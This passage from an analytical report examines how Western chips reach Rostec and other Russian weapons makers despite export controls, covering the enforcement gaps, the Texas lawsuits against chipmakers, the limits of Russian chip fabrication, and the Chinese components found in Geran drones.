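Leaked files come closest to showing how controlled parts reach Russian factories. A private intelligence company called Dallas gave them to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet. Moiseienko writes in *The West Builds the Chips, China Supplies Them, Russia Fires the Missiles* (2026) that the files refer to component deliveries for Oktava, a Rostec plant that makes communications equipment for the Russian military. Moiseienko doesn't say which components or how many.

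The files also contain a sales letter from LifeElectronics, a Russian trader that describes itself as a trusted supplier to High Precision Systems, the Rostec holding behind the Iskander-M. The company had a reason to exaggerate, since it was trying to win business. Other documents list the Western brands it offered, including Xilinx and Altera. The best-documented purchase in the files is an order for Altera FPGAs by a communications plant in Pskov. Papers approved by a defence ministry representative state that the goods were needed for a state defence order, but Moiseienko does not identify the plant as part of Rostec.

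Compel's payment records also point to indirect links with Rostec through three customers. One, Testkomplekt, was a key supplier to Radiopriborsnab, which Rostec subsidiaries ultimately own. Another, EuroMicroTech, displayed a thank-you letter from a Rostec subsidiary on its website. A third listed several Rostec subsidiaries as customers. The payments show that these dealers bought chips from Compel, but not that those chips reached Rostec.

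This gap would be expected if Rostec's factories buy parts as STC did, because a factory that pays a Russian dealer in roubles never appears on an import declaration. Dealers are apparently easy to find. In 2025, Kyiv Independent reporters posing as buyers for a Russian arms manufacturer received numerous offers of American and European chips. The Jetson Orin in the S-71M is still better evidence than the trade records that recent Western parts reach a Rostec subsidiary, although nobody has published the seller's name.

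### Enforcement in Europe and the United States

The EU can list individual companies in third countries, which bars European exporters from selling them dual-use goods and other restricted technology. The list is an annex to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 2014/512/CFSP* (2014), which the Council was still amending in July 2026. Listing a company takes much longer than founding a new one. StateWatch's *Hong Kong and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) reports that 38% of the Hong Kong suppliers it examined were founded after the invasion, and that people from Russia or other former Soviet states founded more than a fifth.

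The EU could also use its strongest measure and restrict exports of certain goods to a whole country. Alex Prezanti, a sanctions lawyer whom the Kyiv Independent's partners interviewed in early 2026, thought it might do this to a country like Kyrgyzstan. Most of the parts come from China, but he thought the EU probably wouldn't restrict exports there because that would amount to a trade war.

Prosecution is left to the member states, an arrangement that Vlasiuk criticised in Bloomberg's *Ukraine Raises Alarm Over Foreign Parts in Russian Drones* (2025). Some states do prosecute; a German court, for example, convicted two people of exporting electronics to Russia using disguised sales and invoices involving Hong Kong and Turkey, according to *Germany*, a case note by the law firm Duane Morris.

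US penalties over Russia have been small. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, imposed six corporate penalties over exports to Russia. They totalled $5.6 million, and two also involved China, according to a count by the law firm Gibson Dunn reported by YAC News. In the same period, the bureau fined one company, Applied Materials, $252 million over exports to China. The Justice Department disbanded KleptoCapture, its task force on Russia sanctions, in February 2025. On 25 November 2026, the bureau made its first additions to the Entity List in more than a year, adding seven companies that it accused of diverting advanced computing chips.

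The bureau says it uses the Entity List and its other tools every day. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July 2026 that its penalties had risen more than 18-fold from 2024 to 2025. That figure covers penalties in general, so large fines over China can raise the total many times over even if cases about Russia remain few and their fines small.

### What manufacturers answer, and the Texas lawsuits

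Companies whose chips are found in Russian drones generally say that they obey the law and don't know how the parts got there. When Yurchenko and partner outlets asked about the recently dated parts in the Geran-4, STMicroelectronics replied that it no longer operates in Russia and has a global trade compliance programme. Vishay said it had blocked all shipments to Russia in February 2022 and works to prevent illegal exports. CTS did not respond.

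These replies may well be true, since a manufacturer can stop selling to Russia and still sell to a distributor whose customers do. The legal question is how thoroughly the manufacturer must check where its parts end up. American exporters have to know their customers and follow up "red flags", meaning signs that a buyer isn't the real user. A group of Ukrainians is now arguing in a Texas court that four companies failed to do so.

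In five lawsuits filed in a Dallas County court in December 2025, plaintiffs accuse Texas Instruments, Intel, AMD and the distributor Mouser of selling to intermediaries that the companies knew, or should have known, were supplying Russia. The suits concern Ukrainians injured or killed in Russian missile and drone attacks. The companies moved the cases to federal court. In February 2026 the plaintiffs dropped their attempt to move them back, The Texas Lawbook reported. One of their lawyers, Mikal Watts, said they had learned that the government had told three of the companies that their practices did not comply with export law.

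The companies want the court to dismiss the case. They argue that export control is a federal matter that Texas law doesn't govern, and that the plaintiffs sued after the two-year deadline (Curriden, 2026, *TI, Tech Firms Want Ukrainian Lawsuit Dismissed*). The plaintiffs answer that the federal export statute expressly leaves other legal remedies open, and that they couldn't have known of the companies' conduct before September 2024.

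Causation looks like the hardest point for the plaintiffs to prove. The companies say nobody has shown whose chips were in the weapons that hit these victims, or that a breach of export rules put them there. They add that Russia could buy many such chips legally before 2022. The date code on a chip from the wreckage could answer the last objection, but it wouldn't identify the sale at which the chip was diverted. Texas Instruments' lawyer told the judge that the products were lawful and had reached Russian weapons "somehow — we don't know how".

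Judge Sidney Fitzwater heard both sides on 19 May 2026 and promised a ruling within weeks (Curriden, 2026, *Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits*). No ruling appears to have become public by early December. In August another group of Ukrainians sued Ubiquiti, a maker of wireless equipment, in New York, alleging that its long-range radio links supported Russian drone operations (TechRadar, *Ubiquiti sued by Ukrainian families*).

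### Have the controls worked?

In August 2022, RUSI researcher Jack Watling told the BBC that Russia would be unable to replace the weapons it had used up in Ukraine if the West could deny it these components (*Tighter export controls on electronics could hamper Russia's war effort*).

Two years later, Watling was much less optimistic. He and Somerville (2024) found that Russia still had access to critical components, had expanded production of its core weapons and had made some of them more sophisticated. They concluded that Western efforts against its arms industry had "failed to have a material impact", but thought this failure was not inevitable. Output of the Geran, a drone Rostec doesn't make, had reached about 3,000 a month by late 2025, according to the Ukrainian Air Force.

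This is strong evidence against the idea that governments could cut Russia off from controlled parts with the tools they were using. It doesn't strictly refute the 2022 argument, because that argument assumed Russia would be cut off, and nobody achieved that.

In *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?*, Kossek and Stewart (2024) conclude from several indicators that Russian procurement has become more expensive and complicated, and count this as evidence that the controls work. But higher prices matter little for the cheapest parts. HUR estimates that each Geran contains eight to 12 German transistors, and Oshuev and Berdnyk found the same kind on sale online for about $6 each. Even at that retail price, 12 transistors would cost $72 per drone, or under $3 million a year for 40,000 drones.

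The evidence on import volume is mixed. SMT-iLogic's imports fell after the US sanctioned it, while Compel's were well above their pre-war average in 2023. But Compel's figures are in dollars, so part of the increase may be traders' mark-ups rather than extra chips. And a fall at one importer may just mean that another took over its orders.

Delays could hurt Russia more than higher prices. Byrne and colleagues estimated in the Orlan study that testing and certifying a changed component takes about three months, in addition to the time needed to find a substitute and fit it into the design. A factory loses that time only if it runs out of the original part. SMT-iLogic's suppliers overlapped. The Indian and Turkish companies were already shipping before the US sanctioned the importer, so a single listing may not have interrupted production.

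Although Vlasiuk has every reason to want tighter sanctions, he told BlackSeaNews in October 2026 that the existing ones bring results, but not enough. His assessment seems about right. The controls have made Russian weapons somewhat more expensive and harder to build, and Russian output might well be higher without them, but there is little sign that they have capped production.

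## How far has Rostec replaced Western chips with Russian and Chinese ones?

Rostec was trying to reduce its need for foreign chips before the full-scale invasion. In April 2021 its chief executive, Sergey Chemezov, said its companies were speeding up work on Russian microelectronics because foreign deliveries could stop at any time, according to Shephard's *Russian self-reliance in microelectronics remains a distant dream*. More than five years later, Rostec has some Russian replacements, but its newest missiles still contain American chips. Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, says an attempt to replace them with Russian chips lasted only about a year.

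### What the Russian plants can make

Ruselectronics, Rostec's electronics holding company, makes many kinds of components. It also has an online marketplace for civilian electronics, where it plans to list more than 10,000 products. Its general director calls the marketplace an effective tool for import substitution (www1.ru's *Effective Import Substitution Tool*), but it doesn't widen the range of chips that Russian factories can produce.

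Rostec has to get more advanced chips from outside its own holding. In 2019 it and the conglomerate Sistema founded the Element group, which includes Mikron, a chipmaker in Zelenograd, near Moscow. Element's shares now trade on the Moscow Exchange. Element also owns shares in Angstrem, another Zelenograd chipmaker, as do Rostec's asset manager RT-Capital and entities linked to Ruselectronics, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Largest Chip Maker Posts 98% Profit Collapse*.

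*Disrupting Russian Air Defence Production* (RUSI, 2025) reports that the most advanced processors Russia can make use Mikron's 90-nanometre process. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC reached 90 nanometres in about 2004.

In 2026 First Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov promised that Russia would master production of 130-nanometre lithography machines that year, www1.ru (2026) reported. A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. These machines would be a generation behind Mikron's current process, so they wouldn't let it make finer chips. They could still be useful, because Mikron relies on imported machines that Western manufacturers no longer service in Russia.

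Angstrem tried to build a plant of the same generation, and in 2008 it guaranteed an €815 million loan for the project. The plant would have made processors, smart cards and electronic passports at 110 to 130 nanometres. The project failed, and Angstrem still owes 236.3 billion roubles ($3.2 billion) to the state development corporation VEB.RF. In February 2026 a court approved an 18-month rescue plan that includes closing unprofitable production lines.

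Angstrem's ordinary business is also weak. Its profit from sales fell from 846.2 million roubles in 2024 to 16.5 million in 2025, on revenue of 4.1 billion roubles, or about $56 million. Its net loss of 206.8 million roubles is a poor measure of how its factories are doing, because the company had to recognise about 290 million roubles in liabilities connected with a failed bank. Without them, it might have made a small profit. The fall in profit from sales is more worrying for Rostec, since Angstrem supplies the defence ministry and arms manufacturers.

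### Why an old process is enough for some chips

A power transistor carries large currents and withstands high voltages, so its structures have to be fairly big anyway. A microcontroller that moves a drone's control surfaces doesn't need to do many calculations, so a 90-nanometre process is usually good enough. Some microcontrollers in current weapons are old designs. The Texas Instruments control chip in the Geran-4 (a jet-powered drone from Alabuga, not Rostec) runs at 150 megahertz and came out in 2007.

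Image recognition is much more demanding. Nvidia's Jetson Orin chips use an 8-nanometre process. The same circuit would need about ten times as much silicon at 90 nanometres as at 28, and more than a hundred times as much as at 8. These ratios are approximate because the names of process nodes no longer closely match physical dimensions, but a 90-nanometre Orin would clearly be too big and use too much power for a small drone.

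Moving a chip's production to a Russian plant can be hard even when the plant has a suitable process. The best-documented case is the Elbrus-90micro, a computer that processes radar data in the S-400 air defence system. Almaz-Antey, not Rostec, makes the S-400, but the case is a good test of Mikron's abilities.

The Moscow company MCST designs the computer's processors. TSMC reportedly stopped working with MCST after the 2022 invasion, and MCST then announced that it would move production to Mikron. Mikron should have been able to make one of the older processors, which needs only a 90-nanometre process, but a newer one needs a 28-nanometre process, which no Russian plant has.

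In autumn 2024 the head of the Russian Academy of Sciences, Gennady Krasnikov, said that Mikron had started making an Elbrus processor. But the 2024 and 2025 financial records of Mikron and MCST, which designs Elbrus, show no business between them, according to *Disrupting Russian Air Defence Production*. The head of a close partner of MCST has also said that Mikron made Elbrus processors only on a pilot scale. In September 2024 the Russian industry ministry put MCST under the management of another chip designer, Elvis, reportedly because MCST had failed to fulfil a state defence order.

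A source told the newspaper Kommersant that MCST had to redesign its processors and that the state would not pay for the work. Each plant has its own rules for the shape and spacing of transistors, so engineers who move a chip to another plant must lay out much of it again and then test it. RUSI's researchers think MCST may still be producing small numbers of processors, either at Mikron or through intermediaries abroad.

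Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, usually improves as a plant makes more of the same chip. A Russian plant that makes only a few thousand military processors a year has little chance to improve its yield and has to spread its fixed costs over few sales. Western manufacturers also sell the same microcontroller to carmakers and appliance makers, so a weapons factory gets a cheap, well-tested product without paying for its development.

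Some Russian products also depend on imported materials. Almaz-Antey's radar engineers prefer circuit-board laminates from the American company Rogers because they lose little of a high-frequency signal and keep their shape as the radar heats up. A radar built with these laminates would still depend on an American supplier even if its chips were Russian.

### From the transistor to the AI module

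Russian manufacturers have made the most progress with simple parts. After a Moscow trade fair in April 2026, NIIET, a chipmaker in the Element group, said that two Russian companies use its radio-frequency power transistors in electronic-warfare equipment (NIIET, 2026). Motor control needs a different kind of power transistor, but Russian and Chinese companies make those too. Geran drones therefore probably use German transistors because they are cheap and easy to get, and an effective ban would be more of a nuisance than a disaster for the manufacturer.

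NIIET also makes microcontrollers for functions that every drone needs. The Russian company Chistoye Nebo uses one in a mobile-data modem for autopilots, and Gudron uses one in controllers for brushless motors. NIIET's account is a sales pitch and mentions no weapon containing these chips, but it does show that Russian microcontrollers are being used outside the laboratory.

At the same fair, NIIET showed test samples of four newer microcontrollers based on RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions a processor carries out. Designers can use it without a licence from a foreign company. But drone makers have little reason to switch from Western microcontrollers while they can still buy them online.

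FPGAs are harder to replace. Russian companies have offered small ones modelled on old Altera products, while Chinese companies such as Gowin sell a much wider range. A Chinese product is the more realistic substitute for a recent FPGA with a processor on the same chip, like the Xilinx Zynq in the Lancet, but engineers would have to rework the design to use it. Published finds from Rostec weapons suggest that they use Western FPGAs, though the Iskander cruise missile that RUSI examined dates from before the 2022 controls.

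Rostec has had little success replacing Western AI modules. The Moscow company Modul designs neural-network processors, but its more advanced ones need a manufacturing process that Russia doesn't have. China has better alternatives, including products from Huawei and Rockchip. Still, Rostec's United Aircraft Corporation used an Nvidia Jetson Orin in the new S-71M missile, even though its engineers presumably had less old software to preserve than the Lancet's designers did.

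| Part | Russian equivalent | Chinese equivalent | What investigators or makers report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power transistor | Yes | Yes, widely sold | NIIET reports Russian ones in electronic-warfare equipment; Gerans (not Rostec) contain German ones |
| Microcontroller | Yes, for simpler jobs | Yes, widely sold | NIIET reports Russian ones in an autopilot modem and motor controllers |
| FPGA | Small, older types | Yes, though weaker at the top end | Western ones in an Iskander cruise missile and the Lancet |
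| Embedded AI module | Processors exist, but the better ones need a foreign plant | Yes | Nvidia modules in the Lancet and S-71M |

Rostec can also delay replacing Western parts by using up old stock. NPO GIPO, an optics company in Rostec's Shvabe holding, assembles the optical guidance module for the Pantsir air defence system. It has historically relied on French sensors, and RUSI's researchers see signs that it still uses ones it bought before 2022. This keeps the Pantsir in production for now, but the company will need another supplier when the sensors run out.

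### Russian chips in the Iskander

The best evidence that Rostec has replaced Western chips comes from the Iskander missile. In September 2025, Vlasiuk said that the 2025 missiles contained fewer American and European components than those of 2022, and more from Russia and Belarus. He said the local chips were poor "so far", but that the missile's performance had not visibly suffered (Kohanets, 2025, *Ukraine Uncovers 100,000+ Western Parts Inside Russian Missiles and Drones*).

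Vlasiuk's statement that Russia had replaced some Western parts with its own chips is fairly credible, because it doesn't help Ukraine's case for tighter sanctions. But he gave no counts, so it is unclear whether Russia had replaced a tenth of the Western parts or most of them. He also didn't say what the Russian chips were used for.

The trend then seems to have reversed. In October 2026 Vlasiuk said that Russia had tried in 2025 to replace the American chips in its ballistic and cruise missiles but had gone back to them in 2026, BlackSeaNews reported. He said American components matter for the missiles' accuracy and other characteristics. This claim suits Ukraine's campaign for sanctions, and he again published no counts. But he also reported the earlier success, and his account is consistent with finds announced two months before.

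In August 2026 Vlasiuk reported that Ukrainian specialists had identified components from 27 American companies in the wreckage of Iskander-M (9M723), Zircon and RM-48U missiles. That figure covers all three types, and the Zircon and RM-48U aren't Rostec missiles. New Iskanders also contain the Kometa, a Russian satellite navigation unit, but most of its components are American, according to DSnews. Counting only whole units would make the Kometa look like a success for import substitution.

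It is uncertain why Russia would go back to American chips. The Russian chips may have performed worse than they first appeared to, or the plants may not have been able to supply enough of them. HUR estimates Russia can make about 110 ballistic missiles a month, so even a modest number of chips per missile adds up to a large order for plants like Mikron and Angstrem. American chips may also have become easier to buy again. Vlasiuk says cooperation with the US reduced or blocked supplies of about ten components, a small part of what a missile contains.

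Russia can build a missile with almost no foreign components. In July 2026, Vlasiuk showed journalists wreckage of the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range ballistic missile that Rostec doesn't make. The wreckage had more than 1,000 Russian components and about 100 Belarusian ones, mostly from 2023 and 2024, according to BlackSeaNews. The dates show that Russian and Belarusian plants are making these parts now, so the missile doesn't depend on leftover Soviet parts.

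However, the Oreshnik is a poor guide to what Rostec could do with its cheaper weapons, because a big strategic missile can carry electronics that are heavier, cost more and use more power than a 12 kg Lancet can. Oreshniks have also reportedly missed their targets by tens of kilometres, possibly because of guidance problems, though nobody has publicly traced this to the Russian chips.

### The Chinese route in the Geran drones

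Buying chips from China avoids most of the problems of building a chip industry. The clearest figures are for the Geran family of drones, which Rostec doesn't make. By May 2026, Chinese components made up 65% of the foreign electronics that investigators had identified in the propeller-driven Geran-2 (Shumlianskyi, 2026, *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology*). Russia can buy these parts without the indirect routes and mark-ups of the grey market.

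The newer jet-powered models look very different. Shumlianskyi obtained the results of examinations of one Geran-4 and one Geran-5:

| Brand's home country | Geran-4, August 2026 | Geran-5, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US | 76 | 81 |
| China | 10 | 11 |
| Taiwan | 7 | 11 |
| Other countries | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 98 | 115 |

American companies' share is 78% in the Geran-4 and 70% in the Geran-5, and the Chinese share is about 10% in both. One possible explanation is that Alabuga's engineers have had years to find cheaper Chinese parts for the Geran-2, whereas they designed the newer drones quickly around chips they already knew. If so, the Chinese share may well rise as the designs mature. But these figures come from a single drone of each type, so it's too early to tell.

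HUR gives a higher Chinese share. One of its officers told Radio Svoboda in August 2026 that about a third of the Geran-4's components were Chinese, although parts from the US, Japan, Germany, Switzerland and other advanced economies dominated. The officer spoke about the drone in general and did not list the components. The estimate may include pumps, antennas and other parts that a count of chips leaves out, and HUR has examined more than one drone.

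Chinese companies also make whole units, which is a bigger source of confusion. Shumlianskyi reports that both jet-powered models have flight computers that a Chinese manufacturer builds specially for Alabuga, with Western chips inside. The Geran-5's power distribution unit also comes from China and is made to Alabuga's specifications. Someone counting units would therefore record the flight computer as one Chinese component, even though it contains dozens of American ones.

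A Ukrainian army engineer opened the on-board computer of a Geran-4 that came down in Poltava Oblast. Militarnyi's *Geran-4's On-Board Computer* (2026) reports that at least 80 of the 105 components identified were American, and that 61 of those came from Texas Instruments or a company it had bought. Texas Instruments' 150-megahertz control chip was on seven of the computer's nine boards. None of the identified parts was Russian, according to InternetUA's summary.

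This computer had more identified parts than the entire Geran-4 in Shumlianskyi's table. The totals evidently depend on how thoroughly the technicians looked and how much of the wreckage was legible, so small differences between two drones mean little. The high American share appears in both examinations and is much more reliable than the totals.

It is less clear where the computer was made. The serial numbers on its boards start with "AL", which Militarnyi took as a sign that Alabuga had made the boards or done the final assembly. A month later, Shumlianskyi, who also wrote the Militarnyi article, reported that the computers came from China. A Chinese factory could have printed Alabuga's code on the boards, or Alabuga could have assembled boards from China, but the computer contains the same American chips either way.

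HUR's officer said that the first 16-element anti-jamming antennas were entirely Chinese and that Alabuga now assembles them itself. A newer 32-element antenna from a Geran-4 resembles a design associated with the Chinese company Harxon but has factory markings that point to Alabuga, according to The Insider's *New anti-jamming antenna on Russian Geran-4 drone resembles design by Chinese company* (2026).

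Alabuga also assembles jet engines from Chinese parts, but the electronic control unit of the Geran-5's engine contains chips from Analog Devices and Texas Instruments.

Mike Monnik, who heads the drone-security company DroneSec, calls Russia's drone programme "critically dependent" on Chinese components, including engines and onboard computers (Meduza's *Russia's new jet drones are better at evading Ukrainian air defenses* (2026)). This is compatible with the high American share, because the Chinese companies that build and deliver the units depend on American chips. A Chinese factory can buy the chips in China, solder them onto a board and export a computer, so Russia may switch to a Chinese supplier and still be using American chips.

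Some weapons from other Russian factories have Russian units in place of the foreign ones in the Iranian originals. In its version of the Geran-2, Almaz-Antey's Kupol plant replaced the Iranian flight controller with a Russian one called the B-101 and the Iranian satellite receiver with a Kometa. *From Shahed to Geran* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Nicole Errera of the Washington research institute CSIS, describes these changes but doesn't identify the chips inside the new units. Given what was found in the Iskander's Kometa, those chips may not be Russian.

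### What this means for Rostec's drones

The Geran figures don't necessarily apply to the Lancet or Kalashnikov's Kub, which are much smaller, come from different engineers and contain different electronics. HUR's combined total for the Lancet and the Scalpel doesn't provide a comparable Chinese share.

HUR's database may eventually allow a better comparison. By 13 November 2026 it held 6,377 components from 214 weapons, according to War & Sanctions' *Foreign components in weapons*. But to measure substitution, investigators would need to examine several Lancets from different years in the same way, record the Russian parts as well as the foreign ones, and open every Chinese module.
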